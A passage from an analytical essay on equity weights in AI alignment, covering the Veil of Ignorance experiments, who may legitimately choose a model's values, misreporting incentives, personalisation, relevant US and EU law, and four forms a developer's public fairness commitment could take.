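*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies of which principle people choose for an AI assistant. Of the 2,508 participants, 2,101 passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The participant chose whether the assistant would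 collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players on dense fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while those behind the veil found out afterwards.

| Study | Participants | Odds ratio for helping the worst off, behind the veil | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 239 | 9.3 | 2.7–37.6 |
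| 2. Larger, preregistered | 890 | 2.6 | 1.5–4.5 |
| 3. Playable game, preregistered | 891 | 2.2 | 1.2–4.0 |
| 4. Participants know the others are bots | 253 | 4.5 | 1.4–16.8 |
| 5. Principles called only "A" and "B" | 235 | no significant effect | |

An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into 72% in favour of the worst off. The two large studies replicate the first, but found a much smaller effect.

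After the harvest, the researchers moved each participant to a random field and asked them to choose again. Some who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by that choice. In study 2, 66% of those in this group who had first chosen behind the veil repeated their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Most people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and were then moved to a poor field switched, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil.

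Weidinger and colleagues attribute the choices to concern for fairness rather than caution. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants explained themselves after choosing, and "I wanted it to be fair" may only describe the option they had picked. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where the other players were bots, so nobody else stood to gain.

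For a developer, the larger problem is that participants could choose only full priority for the worst off or none, so someone who would give the worst off a weight of 2 had no way to say so. The benefit was also easy to compare, since a tree added to the bonus of whoever received it. Wording may matter too, because in study 5 the effect disappeared when participants saw the harvests as bar charts without a description of each principle. These experiments support letting people choose principles from behind a veil, and they suggest that many would give the worst off some priority, but they can't show how much.

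### What gives a company the right to choose

NICE has a legal mandate and answers to the government, whereas a company has customers and shareholders and doesn't gain a mandate by collecting the public's feedback. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that people who rate answers aren't really voting. They don't deliberate, they don't know what policy their choices will produce, and they can't trace afterwards how their choices shaped it. If the public debates whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant list, and then votes, the losing side has a political reason to accept the result. It would have no such reason if a model learned the same rule from thousands of scattered judgments.

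Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, think this criticism confuses putting values into a model, which RLHF does, with choosing those values, which some other procedure can do. An explicit equity weight makes the two easier to separate. People could debate whether the worst-served group should count double before training starts, and the developer would then implement their answer.

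Steingrüber and Baum argue that whether the developer needs anyone's permission depends on whether its choices coerce people. Their example is an assistant that refuses to buy meat. Users who can easily switch assistants or go to the shop are no more coerced than customers of a vegan supermarket, but the refusal does limit what people can do if the assistant has become the standard way to shop. By the same reasoning, a developer with many competitors could adopt a weight of 2 largely on its own authority, but one whose assistant is the only practical way to claim a benefit could not.

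The reply that users can switch assistants works less well for the people equity weights are supposed to help. If every developer trains on similar data, a second-language user who switches may find that the next assistant misreads the same phrasing.

A vote wouldn't settle everything. Steingrüber and Baum point out that any democratic procedure has rules, such as who votes and how, and that someone affected could reasonably reject those rules too. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree on very little. A public consultation might establish that no group should get terrible service without settling what the weight should be.

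Nor can a developer simulate the consultation with language models instead of holding it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites evidence that these models still simulate deliberation on contested ethical questions poorly.

Experts could try to derive a weight instead. One rule that Steingrüber and Baum discuss, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", gives each moral view a probability and averages what the views recommend. Suppose the experts give a 50% chance to the view that group B's benefits should count the same as A's, 30% to a weight of 2 and 20% to a weight of 7. If they measure in units of A's benefit, B's average weight is 2.5, which selects policy Y. If they measure in units of B's benefit, A's average weight is 0.68, so B counts 1.47 times as much as A. That is just short of the 1.5 needed for Y, so the rule selects X. The probabilities are the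 same both times, so the decision depends on how the experts compare the stakes across moral views, and they would have to defend that choice as well.

Followers of Rawls disagree about whether his principles apply to companies. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes one camp that limits them to institutions with legal power to coerce and another that decides by how profound an institution's effects are. In an essay on justice and AI, Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms apply to AI systems in some uses, and that the systems' impact on the worst off must then get particular attention. His claim is more plausible for a model that helps decide who gets housing than for one that writes birthday poems.

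### When a group's preferences don't track its benefit

Extra weight on a group's votes can hurt the group. Suppose 60% of group A prefers the correct answer to a question about a tax deadline, while 70% of group B prefers a wrong answer that sounds more confident. If A makes up 80% of users, B makes up the rest, and all votes count equally, the correct answer wins by 54% to 46%. Doubling B's votes produces a tie, and tripling them makes the wrong answer win, so more of B's members miss the deadline.

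Some preferences are about other people. Members of a disadvantaged group may want the assistant to refuse requests from a group they dislike, and doubling the weight on those preferences would give them power over others rather than better service.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes that preferences are evidence for alignment but not its final standard. For equity weights, this means weighting a measured benefit, such as whether the user filed the tax form correctly, instead of votes. The developer must then decide what counts as a benefit. That decision is easy to defend for a tax deadline but much harder for advice about a marriage, where the developer would do better to follow each user's own wishes without equity weights.

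### Group labels and false claims

Weighting a named group treats its members as interchangeable, and the categories can be crude. In the DemPO experiments, Sana and colleagues matched their panel to the American population but drew it from raters in several countries, so someone abroad could fill a place meant for an American of the same religion or ethnicity. People who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say" had no quota.

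Developers can avoid some of this by giving extra weight to the kinds of prompts a model handles badly instead of to groups of users. Extra training on prompts with second-language phrasing helps anyone who writes that way, without the developer having to ask where they come from. Checking whether the gap has closed still requires knowing which group people belong to, but a panel of paid participants can supply that information without the company labelling every user.

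Weights also give people a reason to exaggerate their complaints if their own ratings determine the levels. At policy X, if group B reports a level of 0.40 instead of 0.50, its weight rises from 1.8 to 2.25 at an inequality aversion of 1, and from 624 to about 7,200 at an aversion of 10.95.

Wojtowicz and colleagues say that misreporting isn't a major issue for today's chatbots but will probably matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. They prove that a rule is safe from misreporting only if other people's reports determine which outcomes are open to each person, and an honest report selects that person's favourite among them. A weight based on someone's own ratings fails this test, since a false complaint can get them a model they like better. A vote with fixed weights passes if people can't lie about which group they belong to. The best way to protect a level-dependent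 weight is to measure the levels with test tasks that users don't grade themselves.

### What personalised models leave unresolved

If every user can have a different assistant, much of the argument about weights disappears. The retired judge gets long formal answers, the surgeon gets short ones, and neither loses anything. Personalisation is probably a better remedy than equity weights for most disagreements about style.

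Personalization doesn't help when one person's answer affects someone else. Schuster and Kilov discuss self-driving cars that protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Giving every passenger the car they prefer could leave pedestrians worse off. Refusals raise the same difficulty. When a user asks for help finding an ex-partner's address, the person who most needs protection isn't in the conversation. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their framework on kidney allocation and the distribution of donated food, where recipients share a single supply.

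An assistant also has to give every user the same facts. If a developer gave each user the account of an election result that they would rate highest, people couldn't rely on the assistant to settle a dispute.

Even if each user has a separate assistant, all the assistants share one training budget. Suppose an hour of engineering work can fix 30 failed conversations a day for native speakers or 20 for second-language users. A developer who counts every failure equally will spend the hour on native speakers, and will keep doing so until those repairs become harder. If the developer gives second-language users a weight above 1.5, the hour goes to them instead. Personalisation may widen the gap between the groups, because it works best for people who use the assistant often and give it plenty of data.

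### The law in the United States and the European Union

The American rule that bears most directly on ideology in language models applies only to federal purchases. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology that includes discrimination by race or sex. Developers must not intentionally encode ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find them.

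Under the order, vendors can meet this rule's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a published equity weight may be safer than a hidden one. Disclosure might not protect a weight on race or sex, given what the order counts as DEI. The order doesn't mention income, schooling or fluency in English.

The White House budget office (OMB) issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the neutrality rule without the words "such as DEI". It requires vendors to provide basic documentation and a way for users to report biased outputs. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias evaluations, and according to the guidance, some will need to compare a model's performance across languages. A developer can therefore measure performance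 gaps and still sell to the government, though some ways of correcting those gaps may not be allowed.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) made the rules mandatory across the department in May. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

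Employment law contains a closer parallel to a fixed group weight. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct a disadvantage. A company that sold a hiring model with such weights would come close to doing what the law forbids. The Supreme Court's 2023 rulings against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina reflect a similar objection to weighting by race. These rules were not written for chatbots, and they don't prevent a developer from improving service for everyone who fails at a task.

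EU law is more open to correcting disadvantage but stricter about the data needed to do it. The EU's race equality directive allows member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, but it doesn't give companies a general licence to do the same. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or health, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It doesn't list income or first language among these categories, although first language can hint at ethnic origin.

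The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary, and allowed only if other data, including synthetic data, would not do. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models, so a developer would need to check the current text. A level-dependent weight, which shrinks as the gap closes, seems easier to describe as bias correction than a fixed weight, which remains after the gap has closed.

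### Four forms a public commitment could take

Suppose the developer wants to move from policy X to policy Y and has to explain the change to group A. A fixed weight of 2 on group B, an inequality aversion of 1 and a minimum level of 0.60 for every group would each select Y from the three original policies. A developer using its own discretion could also select Y.

| Form | What the developer publishes | What it has to measure | Main weakness |
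|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | How much each named group counts | Who belongs to each group | Priority continues after a group catches up |
| Level-dependent weights | The inequality aversion and the scale | Comparable levels with a true zero | Moving the zero can cancel the priority |
| Minimum standards | A level promised to every group | Success on a common test | No extra priority above the minimum |
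| Reported gaps with discretion | Each group's results and the reasons for each decision | Success on a common test | Outsiders can't predict the priority |

A fixed weight is the easiest form to understand but the hardest to defend, because the developer has to tell members of A that their benefits count half as much as B's, and would have to keep saying so even if B became better off than A. If the groups are racial, it is also the form most open to challenge under American law. It makes most sense with an end date, for example to compensate a group whose data the developer neglected in earlier models.

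If the weight depends on how well a group is served, the developer can tell members of group A that they would get the same priority if they were the ones badly served. This is a much better answer, and close to what someone behind a veil of ignorance would want to hear. But few people could check it, because they would have to understand both the scale and the exponent.

With minimum standards, a developer makes the same promise to everyone, including group A. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier laboratory experiments on the veil of ignorance found support for hybrid principles, which guarantee a floor and then maximise the total. An outside tester can check whether an assistant completes at least 60 of 100 standard tasks for each group without agreeing on an exponent.

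A developer could promise a minimum that requires no change. Policy X already meets a minimum of 0.45, for example, while a minimum of 0.70 requires policy Z, which takes 0.16 from each member of A. The developer should therefore publish each minimum with the amount other groups would lose under it, and say what it will do if it can't meet one.

Reporting gaps and deciding case by case is the form closest to NICE's. It suits the current evidence, since nobody has measured a weight for AI services, and it lets a developer consider why a gap exists. But a developer can't easily copy NICE's separation of roles. NICE's committees judge evidence from the companies that sell the products, while an AI developer with discretion would be judging its own model. To make the arrangement credible, the developer would have to let outsiders choose the test tasks, run them and publish the results for each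 group, including unfavorable ones.
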